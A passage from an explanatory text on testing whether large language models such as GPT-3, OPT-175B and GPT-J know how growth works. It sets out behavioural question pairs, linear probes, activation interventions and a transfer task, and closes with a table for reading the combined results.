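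The closest substitute in size is OPT-175B, which Meta built in 2022 as a rough counterpart to GPT-3. It has the same number of layers and the same vector length as GPT-3, and it was trained only on next-token prediction. Meta let researchers apply for the weights. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take 350 gigabytes, so running the model needs at least five 80-gigabyte processors. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, needs only about 12 gigabytes and runs on a single good graphics card.

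EleutherAI also published the text GPT-J was trained on, so researchers with a copy can search it for test items that leaked into it and count how often it mentions adults who have stopped growing. GPT-3 and GPT-J both date from before 2023, when chatbot-written text began to spread across the web. A newer base model such as Llama-3.1 is much more capable, but some of its knowledge may come indirectly from models that companies had tuned on human feedback.

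If OPT-175B passed the growth test, that would show that a passive learner of GPT-3's size can learn this much about growth from text. It would also make it more likely that davinci had learned it, but wouldn't prove it, because Meta used different text and trained the model differently. A failure by OPT-175B or GPT-J would be less informative, because OPT-175B might have learned less from its data than GPT-3 did, and GPT-J is only about one twenty-ninth of GPT-3's size.

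Researchers can check how well OPT-175B substitutes for GPT-3 by giving it tests that GPT-3 has already taken. Davinci's results on typical colours, rotated grids and sentences about missing dogs are on record. If OPT-175B scored about the same on all of these and made similar mistakes, its result on growth would be a reasonable guide to GPT-3's. But researchers can't learn where GPT-3 stored a fact, or whether GPT-3 used that fact, by examining the inside of OPT-175B.

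### The internal half of the test

With open weights, researchers can look for a representation of growth inside the model as well as ask it questions about growth. They should first write down the geometry they expect. They could take the hidden state at the end of phrases such as "a person aged 10" and "an oak aged 10", for every age from 1 to 60. Along a direction that represents the ability to grow taller, the states for people should shift with age until the late teens and then bunch together, while the states for oaks should stay spread out for much longer. The oaks are needed because the model might bunch higher numbers together whatever they describe.

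They could then train a linear probe to read from these states whether the subject can still grow, using only people and animals for training and only plants for testing. They should also make the usual comparisons with random labels and an untrained network. If the probe worked on plants, the states would encode something more general than a list of words for children.

For the intervention, the researchers shift the hidden state for 12-year-old Ana along the probe's direction until it matches the value for a woman of 45. They measure the effect with the log-odds of the answer:

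L = ln [P(yes) / P(no)]

If the model first gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, L is 1.39. After the change, L should fall below zero for the question about growing 7 cm. It should hardly move for questions such as whether Ana can read or what 150 + 7 is. Random changes of the same size should affect L for the growth question much less.

The transfer task checks whether the model uses the same knowledge to learn something new. The researchers fine-tune it on 100 examples about whether a child or a pet will need a larger coat next year, then ask whether various plants will need a larger pot. They repeat this with coat labels that have nothing to do with growth. If the model represents growth in a general way, it should learn the growth-based labels faster than the unrelated ones and apply the same rule to the plants.

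The table combines the two halves of the test. The model passes the pairs if its score is close to people's, including on invented species. "Used" means that a probe can read the structure and the intervention changes the answers as predicted. Success on the transfer task strengthens any interpretation that credits the model with general knowledge.

| Pairs | Structure inside the model | Most likely reading |
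|---|---|---|
| Pass | Used | The model has systematic knowledge of growth and answers with it. |
| Pass | Readable, but not used | The model gets its answers another way, or the researchers edited the wrong layer or direction. |
| Pass | Not found | The model uses many separate associations, or represents growth in a form the probe can't read. |
| Fail | Used | The model has some knowledge of growth but applies it unreliably, as Lenci thought GPT-3 might. |
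| Fail | Readable, but not used | The hidden states contain information about growth that the model doesn't use for these questions. |
| Fail | Not found | The model probably lacks the structure, although a better prompt or probe could still overturn this. |
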